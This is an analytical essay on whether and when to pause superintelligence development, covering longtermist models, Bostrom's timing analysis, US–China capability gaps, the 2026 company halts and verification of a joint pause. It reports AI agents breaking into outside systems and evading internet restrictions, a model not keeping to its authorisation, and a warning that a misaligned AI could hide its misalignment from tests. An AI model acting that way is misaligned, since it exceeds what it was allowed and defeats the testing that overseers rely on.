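Barnett answers that happiness counts the same whether someone pursues it for themselves or creates it for others, and asks why humans should be more inclined than AI systems to create it. His question is a good one, because MacAskill estimates that a surviving humanity would achieve only 5–10% of the possible value, so AI systems would not have to achieve much to match it. But by the same reasoning, an AI civilisation that never tried to create good lives might achieve much less than that.

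### Uncertain minds

AI systems may not be conscious, in which case a future run by them might contain nobody who can enjoy it. Suppose a human future is worth 100 points, and an AI future is worth the same if AI systems are conscious and nothing if they aren't. If they have a 70% chance of being conscious, the expected value of an AI future is 70 points, and reducing takeover risk by one percentage point is worth 0.3 points. Barnett replies that AI systems could also be more conscious than humans, or produce more well-being from the same energy. Conscious AI systems would have to be worth 43% more than humans to bring the expected value back to 100.

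An AI-run future could also have negative value. One commenter on *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* points out that fear and stress may be useful to intelligent minds and could be common among working AI systems. If an AI-run future were worth −50, a one-point reduction in risk would be worth 1.5 points.

Counting preferences instead of experiences may not avoid the problem. A philosopher featured in Qureshi and Wiblin's podcast interview suspects that genuine autonomy might require consciousness, because conscious experience may be what justifies a rational agent's beliefs. If so, an unconscious AI might not have preferences that matter morally. Carlsmith, in *The stakes of AI moral status*, points out that AI systems could soon do most of civilisation's thinking, so wrongly granting or denying them moral status could be an enormous mistake.

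Some supporters of delay accept that AI minds could matter. A comment on *A reflection on the posts I have written* reports that an annual survey of effective altruists asked whether most of the future's expected value lies in the experiences of digital or other non-biological minds. Overall, 22% agreed and 47% disagreed. Among those who rated AI risk a top priority, 37% agreed and 30% disagreed. But people who expect digital minds to matter need not think that any AI that takes over will create good ones.

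### Better successors

Someone who would happily hand the future to AI systems might still want time to choose them well. Another commenter on *A reflection on the posts I have written* suggests studying how to give AI systems helpful social instincts and traits that make peaceful coalitions easier. Researchers could also develop better lie detectors and avoid creating the first powerful systems during a contest among AIs.

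This reply also challenges Barnett's claim of symmetry. Suppose an AI-run future is equally likely to be worth 20 or 180, so that its average is 100, the same as a human-run future. If people waited, learned which was true and chose the better option, they would get 180 half the time and 100 the other half, for an average of 140. Waiting can therefore be valuable even when the two futures are worth the same on average. It keeps the choice open, since people can still build successors after a delay but probably can't undo a takeover.

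Barnett doubts that people would use the time this way. They might instead train AI systems to serve human interests and entrench existing prejudices. In the example, waiting gains nothing if humans would refuse to hand over even to successors worth 180. He also denies that delay keeps every option open, since people now alive will keep dying and a new generation will replace them. He would rather give AI systems legal rights and a peaceful place in society, with restraints on anyone, human or AI, who threatens violence. How people would spend the extra time probably depends on who runs the pause.

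### Caring about human values

Some critics deny that morality has to be impartial between humans and their replacements. One commenter tells Barnett that if classical utilitarianism permits exterminating people to make room for happier beings, that is a reason to reject it. Greenblatt says he cares about what he would value after reflection, not about a simplified utilitarian formula.

Barnett calls the wish to preserve humanity for its own sake "human species preservationism". He thinks it discriminates by species in a way that utilitarians usually reject, and that it can be harsh towards actual humans. Someone who held it might delay a cure for ageing by 100 years, letting billions of people die, to make extinction one percentage point less likely. He also doubts that most people hold it. Elsewhere, he cites a study by Schubert and colleagues in which participants did not find human extinction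 uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way.

The charge of speciesism doesn't fit every critic. Shah says genetically engineered people and humans uploaded onto computers seem broadly fine to him, because he expects their values to stay close to his. He objects to successors that don't share his values, whatever they are made of, so evidence that AI systems would share them could change his mind. Someone who values the continuation of humanity for its own sake could accept that AI systems would be conscious, happy and kind, and still oppose being replaced by them.

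## The longtermist case for delay, and for a short pause late on

Longtermists who want a long delay start from the premise that humanity can still build superintelligence after waiting, but probably can't try again after losing control of one.

Suppose building superintelligence today carries either a 2% or a 50% risk of existential catastrophe, and nobody knows which, but the two are equally likely. Building now gives a 74% chance of a good future. Alternatively, people could spend ten years finding out which risk is the true one, with a background hazard of 0.1% a year. If it is 2%, they then build. If it is 50%, they spend another forty years reducing it to 10% before building. This plan gives about a 91% chance of a good future. Compared with building now, it lowers that chance by about one percentage point if the risk was low all along and raises it by about 36 points if the risk was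 high.

Waiting also carries irreversible risks, since a ban might become permanent or another catastrophe might come first. But a world that could enforce a ban for decades would have learned to cooperate well enough to reduce many of its other dangers. Its scientists could also develop some of the technologies people hope to get from AI.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the most pessimistic case for a long delay in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). As Bostrom summarises it, they think superintelligence would almost certainly mean doom. They want a global treaty, with no end date, that bans advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. But they seem to want superintelligence eventually, and suggest that genetically engineered "supergeniuses" could help people build it safely.

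By Binder's timing rule, such pessimists should wait even when the background hazard is high. If the risk from AI is 95% and research lowers it by one percentage point a year, the chance of success rises from 5% to 6% in the first year. That is a 20% increase, so waiting is worthwhile at any background hazard below 20% a year. For someone who puts the risk at 20% and expects the same progress, the limit is 1.25% a year, as in the earlier example.

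Ord's position shows that a longtermist can want a moratorium without expecting doom. He thinks self-improving AI will probably not cause an explosion in capabilities, but according to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he finds one credible enough to favour a moratorium on superintelligence now. Others want to stop early because nobody knows which abilities are dangerous. *Stop AI Now* compares this to playing chess against a much stronger player, where you know you will lose but not how. Testers who check only whether a system helps people make bioweapons or hack could miss other dangerous things a cleverer system might do.

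### A month at the right moment

A short pause might achieve much more if it came late. Until near-final systems exist, safety researchers have to study weaker ones and guess which methods will still work on more capable systems. Once they have the real system, they can test it under controlled conditions, raise its capabilities slowly while looking for failures, and use it to help with safety research.

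Bostrom turns this into a two-phase model in his 2026 paper. Phase 1 lasts until AGI is ready to deploy, and Phase 2 is any deliberate pause after that. He expects safety to improve very quickly for the first weeks or months of Phase 2 and fairly quickly for about another year. He then expects progress to return to its Phase 1 pace for several years and finally become very slow, because researchers solve the easiest problems first.

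The paper covers only the interests of people alive now and leaves the impersonal analysis for later, so it is not a longtermist case for speed. But a longtermist can accept its account of how safety improves. The table illustrates that account with invented numbers, starting from a 20% risk when AGI is ready.

| Stage of the pause | Fall in risk | Risk at the end |
|---|---|---|
| First three months | 10% a month | 14.6% |
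| Next year | 3% a month | 10.1% |
| Next five years | 5% a year | 7.8% |
| Ten years after that | 0.5% a year | 7.4% |

Each fall is a share of the remaining risk. The first month cuts the risk by two percentage points. If the risk had been falling by 5% a year before AGI was ready, an extra month at that stage would have cut it by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

With these numbers, a 15-month pause maximizes the life expectancy of people now alive. A longtermist facing a background hazard of 0.1% a year should wait about six years, until the last and slowest stage begins. After that, further waiting adds more background risk than it removes in AI risk.

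If the decision-maker can also speed up Phase 1, doing so is often best in Bostrom's model, because it brings forward the period of rapid safety progress. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Only the advice to go slowly at the end carries over easily to longtermism. Suppose developers cut five years from Phase 1 and so lose five years of safety progress at 5% a year. For the longtermist, the risk at the end of the six-year pause is then 10.1% instead of 7.8%, and the only gain is avoiding half a percentage point of background hazard. People now alive do much better from the same choice, because although their risk after 15 months rises by three points, about 12% of them would have died in those five years.

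A pause also leaves time for tests. In another of Bostrom's models, the risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, with an average of 50%. A system's chance of failing each test equals its risk. One pass lowers the average estimate to about 20%, and one failure raises it to about 80%. The best plan is therefore to launch or keep working depending on the results, rather than to fix a date.

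The model assumes that a dangerous system will tend to fail its tests. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Häggström warns that a misaligned superintelligence might understand its situation well enough to hide its misalignment, and says that present systems show early signs of such awareness. If he is right, passing a series of tests would be much weaker evidence of safety.

### Pause now or later?

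In 2026, Forethought researchers and their critics discussed whether to pause now or later. One researcher tentatively guessed that a pause would do about ten times as much good once AI could speed up the necessary research, and so preferred an international pause in two years to one now. The researcher doubted that a pause just after GPT-4's release in 2023 would have achieved anything useful, and worried that another fruitless pause could discredit the idea.

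A critic asked why there could be only one pause. A first pause might create the institutions for a second and give researchers time to make the next AI systems better advisers. The critic also feared that AI would improve faster at coding and manipulating people than at philosophy and long-term strategy, where feedback is slow and training data scarce. A late pause might then begin with systems that were good at defending bad ideas. The researcher was more hopeful about philosophy, because it needs only thinking, while scientists have to wait for experiments.

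If a later pause is ten times as valuable, an early one is still worth having unless it lowers the chance of the later one by more than ten percentage points. A company pausing alone could well lower it that much, because each pause uses up some of the company's lead. An international pause uses up no lead if everyone obeys it, so its effect on later pauses depends mostly on politics.

Grace expects the political effect to be good. In *AI pause the case for ASAP*, she argues that people doubt a pause is possible partly because nobody has managed one, and that you don't want to try the most important action in the world for the first time when it matters most. She also thinks that governments would take a while to stop development, and that nobody can tell exactly how dangerous new models are. One commenter replies that recent American controls on an Anthropic model show that a government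 can act quickly, though a deal with China would take longer. Another points to the COVID-19 pandemic, which taught scientists a lot but may have left the public less willing to accept restrictions again.

Waiting until AI reaches human level could make a pause harder to obtain. *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* (Dickens, 2026) argues that such systems would be very profitable, so companies would lobby harder to continue. Systems able to speed up safety research could also speed up capabilities research, perhaps by more, because progress on capabilities is easier to measure. If one person in a garage could then do what now takes a team of PhDs, inspectors would struggle to find secret projects. But Dickens concedes that mass unemployment might create enough public anger to outweigh these obstacles. He also notes that by the time governments agree to pause "as soon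 as possible", AI may already have reached human level.

The Forethought researcher preferred slowing down to stopping, for the same total delay, because developers could then deal with problems as they appeared. Such a slowdown could still feel very fast. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox posted, Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, said that the first principle of his proposal, Plan A, is to buy time. He would replace a sudden explosion of AI research with steady yearly progress. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), the economy would still roughly double every year under the plan, and only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s. Some supporters of delay and some opponents of a "slowdown" may therefore want much the same speed for the next few years, and disagree mainly about what should happen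 when AI can do its own research.

### Surgery for people now alive

Bostrom begins his paper with a simple choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. If superintelligence succeeded, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching has a chance x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

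(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or when x is below about 97%. More generally, with yearly death rates m₀ before and m₁ after a successful launch, and quality of life q₀ and q₁, the condition is

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) ÷ (q₁ × m₀).

If a successful launch added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33%. If life afterwards were also twice as good, the threshold would rise to 67%.

He then lets people wait while safety improves. In the simplest version, they should launch once the risk has fallen to

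(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r),

where r is the rate at which the risk falls. The table compares this with Binder's rule for a longtermist who faces a background hazard of 0.1% a year.

| Risk today | Yearly fall in that risk | Best wait for people now alive | Best wait for the longtermist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | none | 79 years |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 29 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 7 years |
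| 20% | 90% | 1.3 years | 2.7 years |
| 80% | 1% | 14 years | 217 years |
| 80% | 10% | 14 years | 42 years |
| 80% | 50% | 4.6 years | 9 years |
| 80% | 90% | 1.9 years | 3.3 years |

The longtermist's best wait is longer in every row because people now alive lose far more by waiting, as some of them will die of ordinary causes in the meantime. The two answers are closest when safety improves very fast, because nobody would need to wait long if researchers could remove 90% of the remaining risk each year. A longtermist who expects such progress can therefore agree with Bostrom about a short pause while rejecting his view of whose interests count.

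Bostrom's further adjustments move the best date without changing the general pattern. Caring less about later years of life favours waiting longer, unless life after AGI would be so much better that impatience favours speed. Treating each extra year as worth less than the one before makes people more cautious. Giving extra weight to the worst off tends to make the best date earlier, because the old, the sick and the poor have more reason to hurry than young and comfortable people.

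Better medicine could greatly lengthen the optimal delay. If people became confident that age-related decline would soon fall by 90%, a fifty-year delay would expose them to no more risk of death than a delay of less than ten years does now.

### Häggström and other critics

Häggström finds Bostrom's paper alarming, especially because Bostrom's earlier work did so much for longtermism. He calls the sentence that sets future generations aside "a kind of deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom say that he was only following one moral view to its conclusions. Häggström thinks researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish first, and fears that policymakers will take the results literally.

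He also doubts that the model captures what people now alive want. He expects ordinary people to find it absurd to accept even a 1% risk of being killed by AI in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. He would require informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone built superintelligence. That would protect people from a gamble they reject, but future people can't vote, and a majority of the living could still choose to hurry for their own benefit.

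Other critics objected online that people care about their children and humanity's future, even if they care less about future people than about themselves. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it might be part of a more plausible view and was worth studying separately. He added that governments spend far more on present citizens than on distant generations. His critics accepted this, but pointed out that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

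Even a little concern for future people greatly changes the model's results. One reader proposed letting people give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. If a 20% initial risk falls by 10% a year, this change lengthens the wait from eight months to about 11 years and lowers the risk at launch from 19% to 6%. This is probably the most useful reply for a longtermist, because it keeps the rest of the model and shows how much the conclusion depends on ignoring the future completely.

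Another objection concerns a footnote in which Bostrom allows the risk to be read as the expected share of humanity that dies. By the simple formula, killing 97% of people so that the rest could live for 1,400 years would be an improvement, since average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42. His adjustment for the falling value of extra years avoids this result. But when applied to the simple choice, it lowers the highest acceptable risk from 97% to about 93%, so the same trade would still be acceptable if 8% of people survived.

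In the simplest timing model, replacing the figure of 1,400 years with a longer one has little effect on the best time to launch. Some readers thought the figure was arbitrary and that a longer one would favour launching at once almost everywhere. But even with a million years, the best wait in the same 20% case only falls from eight months to five, because the chance of reaching the long life at all matters most.

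Critics also complained that the paper never estimates the chance that better medicine or cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) could let people live much longer without superintelligence. Bostrom agreed that progress on either would justify a longer delay, but noted that hardly anyone signs up for cryonics and that progress against ageing has been slow. He saw the possibility that AI short of superintelligence might help with ageing as another reason to pause late.

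### Three kinds of pause

Bostrom is most favourable to a pause in which the leading developer uses up its own lead, because it needs no new regulator and is less likely to become permanent. But he thinks current leads last only a few months, and it isn't clear who is ahead.

A government moratorium could last longer but would be more likely to outlast its purpose, especially if it came from a political movement that treated superintelligence as shameful. An exemption for national security could also move AI work into the armed forces, with less public oversight and more danger of a coup. An international ban might avoid that by covering everyone, but tight worldwide enforcement would make the world more likely to abandon superintelligence permanently. He is more open to a limited deal in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors check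 that their biggest data centres are idle.

He lists many ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire:

- It comes too early, people decide it was pointless, and they refuse to pause when it would help.
- Regulation produces paperwork and slows useful products without reducing the serious risks.
- Work moves to secret projects or less scrupulous developers.
- Governments see how important AI is and compete harder, or accuse one another of cheating and come into conflict.
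- Nobody heeds the warnings, no catastrophe follows, and safety researchers lose credibility.
- The economy suffers, and people come to see politics as a fight over limited resources.
- Some campaigners turn to violence, or AI companies unite to play down the risks.
- The world remains exposed to dangers that better AI could have reduced.

He also lists illiberal enforcement, an overhang of computing power and a ban that never ends. But he grants that even a failed campaign might bring more money for safety research.

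One critic answered that much of the list describes pauses that fail, which doesn't show that a successful pause would be bad or that acceleration would be safer. That is a fair reply to anyone who uses the list to argue for speed, but campaigners can't be sure that the pause they get will succeed. Suppose a campaign has a 30% chance of producing a good pause, which cuts the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points, and otherwise produces a bungled one. If a bungled pause adds three points of risk, the campaign lowers the risk by 0.9 points on average. If it adds five, the campaign raises the risk by half a point on average.

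## Whether a slowdown changes who leads, and whether rivals will slow together

Longtermists on both sides accept that a pause does more harm than good if it only moves work to less scrupulous developers. They disagree about how likely that is. The likelihood depends largely on how far ahead the more careful developers are and whether the others would also agree to stop.

### The measured gaps

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests of AI models into one score, its Capabilities Index, on which OpenAI's GPT-5 gets 150. Since September 2024 the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, so dividing a gap in points by that rate gives a rough lead in time. The table lists this estimate in months for some leading models of early 2026, using scores Epoch AI published in May.

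| Model | Company | Released in 2026 | Score | Months behind GPT-5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | April | 159.4 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | February | 156.6 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | April | 156.2 | 2.7 |
| Muse Spark | Meta | April | 155.1 | 3.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot (China) | April | 151.6 | 6.6 |

The margins of error overlap even between the first and last rows, although some of the error is probably common to all the models. The scores also leave out anything companies have not released. Still, the leads between American companies are clearly short, and first place can change quickly. Google took the record from OpenAI on 31 March 2025 and lost it 16 days later.

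No American company seems to lead the next one by as much as six months, the careful developer's lead in the earlier example. Whether losing first place would matter then depends on which competitor took it and whether that competitor is less careful.

The gap between countries is larger. According to Epoch AI, American developers built every model that led its index between 2023 and the end of 2025. Chinese developers publish many of the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones is a rough guide to China's position. Britain's AI Security Institute measured this lag only for hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a newer estimate for the same skills. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek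 V4 more broadly, on subjects from mathematics to software engineering.

| Measured by | Comparison | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023–2025 | Chinese models behind American ones | General index | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, January–May 2026 | Open-weight models behind closed ones | General index | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 behind leading American models | Nine benchmarks in five fields | About 8 months |
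| AISI, July 2026 | Two Chinese open-weight models behind closed ones | Hacking only | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 behind closed models | Hacking only | 6 to 7 months |

These figures differ partly because analysts convert scores into months in different ways. The commentator scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that progress comes in jumps, one model at a time. An analyst can compare a follower with the leading model that scored just above it, the one that scored just below it, or a smooth trend line. Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6 in April 2026, was five months behind Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5, and more than eight months behind GPT-5, which scored 150. The trend line gives a lag between the two.

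The measured lag also depends on which tests are used. Developers can train their models, deliberately or not, on public test questions. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and finds that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. CAISI included two tests that developers had not seen, which may help explain why it estimates a longer lag than Epoch AI does.

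Reports that China has caught up usually give the gap as a percentage. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026) reports that the gap has "effectively closed", according to Stanford University's AI Index, because Anthropic's best model was only 2.7% ahead in March. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3% in October, after DeepSeek's newest model scored 81.1 on a set of tests where Anthropic's scored 83.4. But a percentage doesn't show how long the follower would need to catch up, and it varies greatly from one test to another. On a different index, cited in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, the best Chinese model scored 47 in late 2026 and the best American one 65, a gap of 28%.

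A model can also be close to the frontier overall but far behind in a dangerous skill. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on that second index in July 2026, though The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that it had dropped to ninth by mid-September. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), testers gave it 41 real flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser. It never used one to take full control of the program, while the best American models did so with about 20. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

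None of these tests directly measures how well AI can do AI research, the ability most likely to turn a small lead into a large one. If the general figures are a fair guide, American developers could all stop for four to eight months before Chinese developers caught up, much less than the one to two years that Aschenbrenner and Anthropic hope for.

### Chips, imitation and theft

American export controls are meant to lengthen that lead by keeping the best chips out of China. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese companies got around them by renting chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia, until the US Department of Commerce tightened its rules. Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, has reportedly postponed releases as a result. DeepSeek is moving to chips from the Chinese company Huawei, but published figures show that, when running a model, one of Nvidia's new Rubin chips can do about 25 times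 as many calculations a second as Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT.

Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from DeepSeek's progress. He thinks Chinese researchers are learning to get more out of their hardware, which could weaken the effect of US export controls. The controls are also looser than they might be, since the US government lets Nvidia sell some fairly advanced chips to China under licence.

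Followers can also copy leaders through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one. This is much cheaper than discovering the same abilities from scratch. On 8 September 2026, the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of aggressively distilling American models. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that their progress depends on it. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic strengthened its defences in October and that DeepSeek is struggling with such measures. It suggests that the Chinese lag could grow from between three and six months to about nine. The nine-month figure is a guess about what will happen if the restrictions work.

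The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also explain why Kimi K3 is so much weaker at hacking than its general rank implies. Kimi K3 may have learned from the public versions of American models, which have safeguards against helping hackers, and a model copied this way would lack the abilities that the developer withholds from customers.

Whether a pause changes who leads depends heavily on how much followers copy. A Chinese developer that mainly copies could match the last American model on sale, but would then have no better model to learn from. One that makes its own discoveries could surpass it. A short lag in normal times is therefore weak evidence that Chinese developers would take the lead during an American pause, because copying shortens the lag without giving the copier experience in making new advances.

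Theft, by contrast, could remove the whole lead overnight. A thief who obtained a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, would have the complete system and could keep improving it. A pause increases this danger because the leader's best model stays the best in the world for longer, which gives spies more time to steal it. A company that plans to pause for six months therefore needs much better security than one that will replace its model in two months.

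No agreement can recall open-weight models that developers have already published. AISI notes that people can remove the safeguards from these models and run copies on private machines, where nobody can monitor their use. A pause in 2027 would leave everyone free to build on the models public by then, which on current figures would include some only a few months behind the best.

### The pauses of 2026

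In the summer and autumn of 2026, the two leading American companies each stopped some of their work for safety reasons while their competitors carried on. OpenAI halted work after its agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a security test in July. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes OpenAI's halts. Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a month after admitting that its models had breached three organisations in badly configured tests. OpenAI halted more work in September, after an agent in training got round restrictions on its internet access. Later that month, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

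| What stopped | For how long | Some releases by rivals around that time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | xAI's Grok 4.6, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 |
| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | On hold until 28 August | DeepSeek's experimental V4 Flash |
| Anthropic's outside hacking tests and its riskier training environments | Several weeks, announced on 31 August | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September |
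| OpenAI's other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | From late September, until it is confident in new safeguards | Google's Gemini 4 Argon, to limited users |
| OpenAI's release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October, then shelved | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro |

No Chinese company took the lead. By late 2026 the top public model on the index that Tom's Hardware cites was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI, Google and Meta were still ahead of the best Chinese developer. OpenAI lost first place to Anthropic, but Anthropic had already moved ahead with Claude Opus 5.5, launched on 22 September, before the news about GPT-6.1. On this evidence, when one American company holds back, the company that benefits is likely to be another American one.

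The halts were too short and too partial to show much more than that. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after it restarted its largest run, so customers barely noticed a delay. Frontier scores on Epoch AI's index rise by 14 points a year, or about half a point every two weeks, while the margin of error for GPT-5.5 Pro alone spans nearly 12 points. Even if the pause had set OpenAI back two full weeks, nobody could have detected it in the scores.

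Rivals also had no time to respond, since they had planned their August and September releases months earlier. To exploit a pause, a competitor would have to hire researchers, buy chips and train a larger model, and the results might take a year to appear. A six-month halt would set a developer back about seven points, roughly the gap between GPT-5.5 Pro and Kimi K2.6 in the spring, so a long delay could change the ranking even though these short ones could not.

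The episode counts against the idea that competition makes any pause impossible. Two rivals with a lot of money at stake both stopped valuable work during the same summer, apparently without an agreement, because their own systems had frightened them. A worse incident might persuade more companies to stop, and for longer, but it would be dangerous to rely on one to make companies coordinate.

### Attempts at coordination

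In his January essay, Amodei saw no way to make authoritarian countries stop. On 12 September 2026, two months after the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposes three steps: AI companies would let independent evaluators work inside them, the industry would coordinate on the pace of progress, and finally governments would cooperate globally, which would have to include China. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what others did.

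That order fits the displacement argument well. A company can host evaluators first because doing so barely reduces its lead, but slowing down would reduce it a lot unless rivals slowed down too. An agreement among competitors to hold back products might also break competition law unless the government approved it.

Nobody who answered Amodei promised to go more slowly if the others did. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. President Trump said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and later said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

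On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. It doesn't limit how fast they develop AI, so it is closer to Amodei's first step than to his second. It could still help later, because companies that already have auditors would find it easier to prove that they had stopped.

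Talks with China have gone a little further than sceptics might have expected, but on narrower subjects. At their September summit, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold what the White House calls a Super Intelligence Dialogue, with a meeting due by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Before the next meeting, in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks should prevent misunderstandings, keep human judgement in control and let the two sides share good ways of testing advanced models. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* also reports his warning that the countries should have no illusions about their differences.

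Bessent said after the November meeting that the two presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. At a regional summit in Shenzhen at about the same time, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Some American politicians disagree, including Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, who called on Congress to urgently pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

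Shared testing methods would help the two sides agree on which systems a pause should cover, and an incident channel could stop one side from mistaking the other's accident for a secret programme. But none of this is an agreement to slow down, and neither government has publicly offered one. Grace's point that China could propose a joint slowdown and the American fear that China would refuse one both remain untested.

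### Checking an agreement

A joint pause protects the leader only if the leader can detect a rival's cheating in time. The faster a cheating rival could catch up, the better the inspections need to be.

Suppose a rival is seven months behind and starts a secret project on the first day of the pause, and inspectors have a 20% chance of discovering it each month. The chance that it stays hidden for all seven months is 0.8⁷, or about 21%. If the rival is only two months behind, the chance is 64%. Suppose also that a pause that holds cuts the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points, while one that a cheat wins adds 20. The pause is then worthwhile if the chance of successful cheating is below one in three. With a seven-month lead, these rather weak inspections would be good enough even against a rival that was certain to cheat. With a two-month lead, inspectors would need about a 42% chance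 of discovery each month. (The numbers are invented, and they assume that the pause can continue once inspectors have stopped the cheat.)

The largest projects are the easiest to check. A data centre that trains a leading model uses as much electricity as a city, so satellites can find it, and inspectors on the ground can tell whether it is running at all. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, which makes it possible to track the chips. But as the rented data centres show, knowing where a chip is doesn't reveal who is using it.

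It is much harder to tell what a busy data centre is doing, because the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions with an old one. When OpenAI halted some of its training in August, it kept serving customers, so an outside observer would have struggled to notice the change. An agreement to shut down data centres altogether would be simple to verify but would also end the services people pay for. An agreement to ban only training would require inspectors to check what is happening inside the data centres.

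Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to check whether rivals are keeping to limits on AI training. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a copy of part of the model it was working on. Developers would keep records of their training runs, and inspectors could repeat small portions of the work to check that the declared runs had produced the saved copies. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could build up a hidden stock. Nobody operates such a system yet, and it would need the cooperation of chip makers.

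People inside a company could learn more than any of these methods would reveal, because they could read its plans and talk to its staff. Amodei's embedded evaluators are meant to check safety, but they would also notice if a company broke a promise to pause. If American and Chinese laboratories each accepted evaluators trusted by the other country, the two countries would have much of what they need to verify a pause. Both governments would find this hard to accept, since each accuses the other of stealing technology.

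Researchers can look for better methods with a few chips and a whiteboard, and nobody has a good way to verify that they have stopped. Better methods would allow a hidden project to be smaller every year, so verification is much more promising for a pause of a year or two than for a ban that has to last for decades.

### Findings that would show a joint delay can work

The best evidence would come from an actual joint pause that lasted long enough for testers to measure the gap between rivals and find that it had stayed about the same. Testers could probably detect six months of unrestrained progress by a rival if they used questions that neither side had seen before. If a country's models improved much faster than its declared work could explain, that would be a sign of cheating.

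Researchers could learn from how Chinese developers fare now that American companies are making distillation harder. If Chinese progress slows sharply, those developers probably depend on American discoveries and would have trouble taking the lead on their own. If it continues at the same speed, an American pause is riskier and a joint one is more necessary. The reported delays at Z.ai and DeepSeek's difficulties suggest dependence, but chip shortages could explain some of them just as well.

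Governments could also test the inspectors. One team could hide a training run among ordinary work in a large data centre while another tried to find it. Repeating the exercise would show how many months a real cheat could expect to go undetected. Advocates of delay should want this time to be well below the measured lead. If most hidden runs went undetected for a year, there would be a strong case against even a signed agreement.

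Political evidence that rivals will slow together would be a written limit that both Washington and Beijing accepted even though each had to give something up, such as a cap on the size of training runs with inspections at a few named sites. A small agreement that survived a first accusation of cheating would be stronger evidence than a broad declaration. The agreement would also have to let other countries join, since a company in a third country could start from the published open-weight models and would need only the chips.

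## Whether racing or slowing makes the transition more dangerous

Even a joint pause that everyone kept to might not make AI safer, and a developer that wins by hurrying might build more dangerous AI than a slower developer would have. The case for speed assumes that racing itself adds little risk, while the case for delay assumes that slowing down reduces risk.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds.

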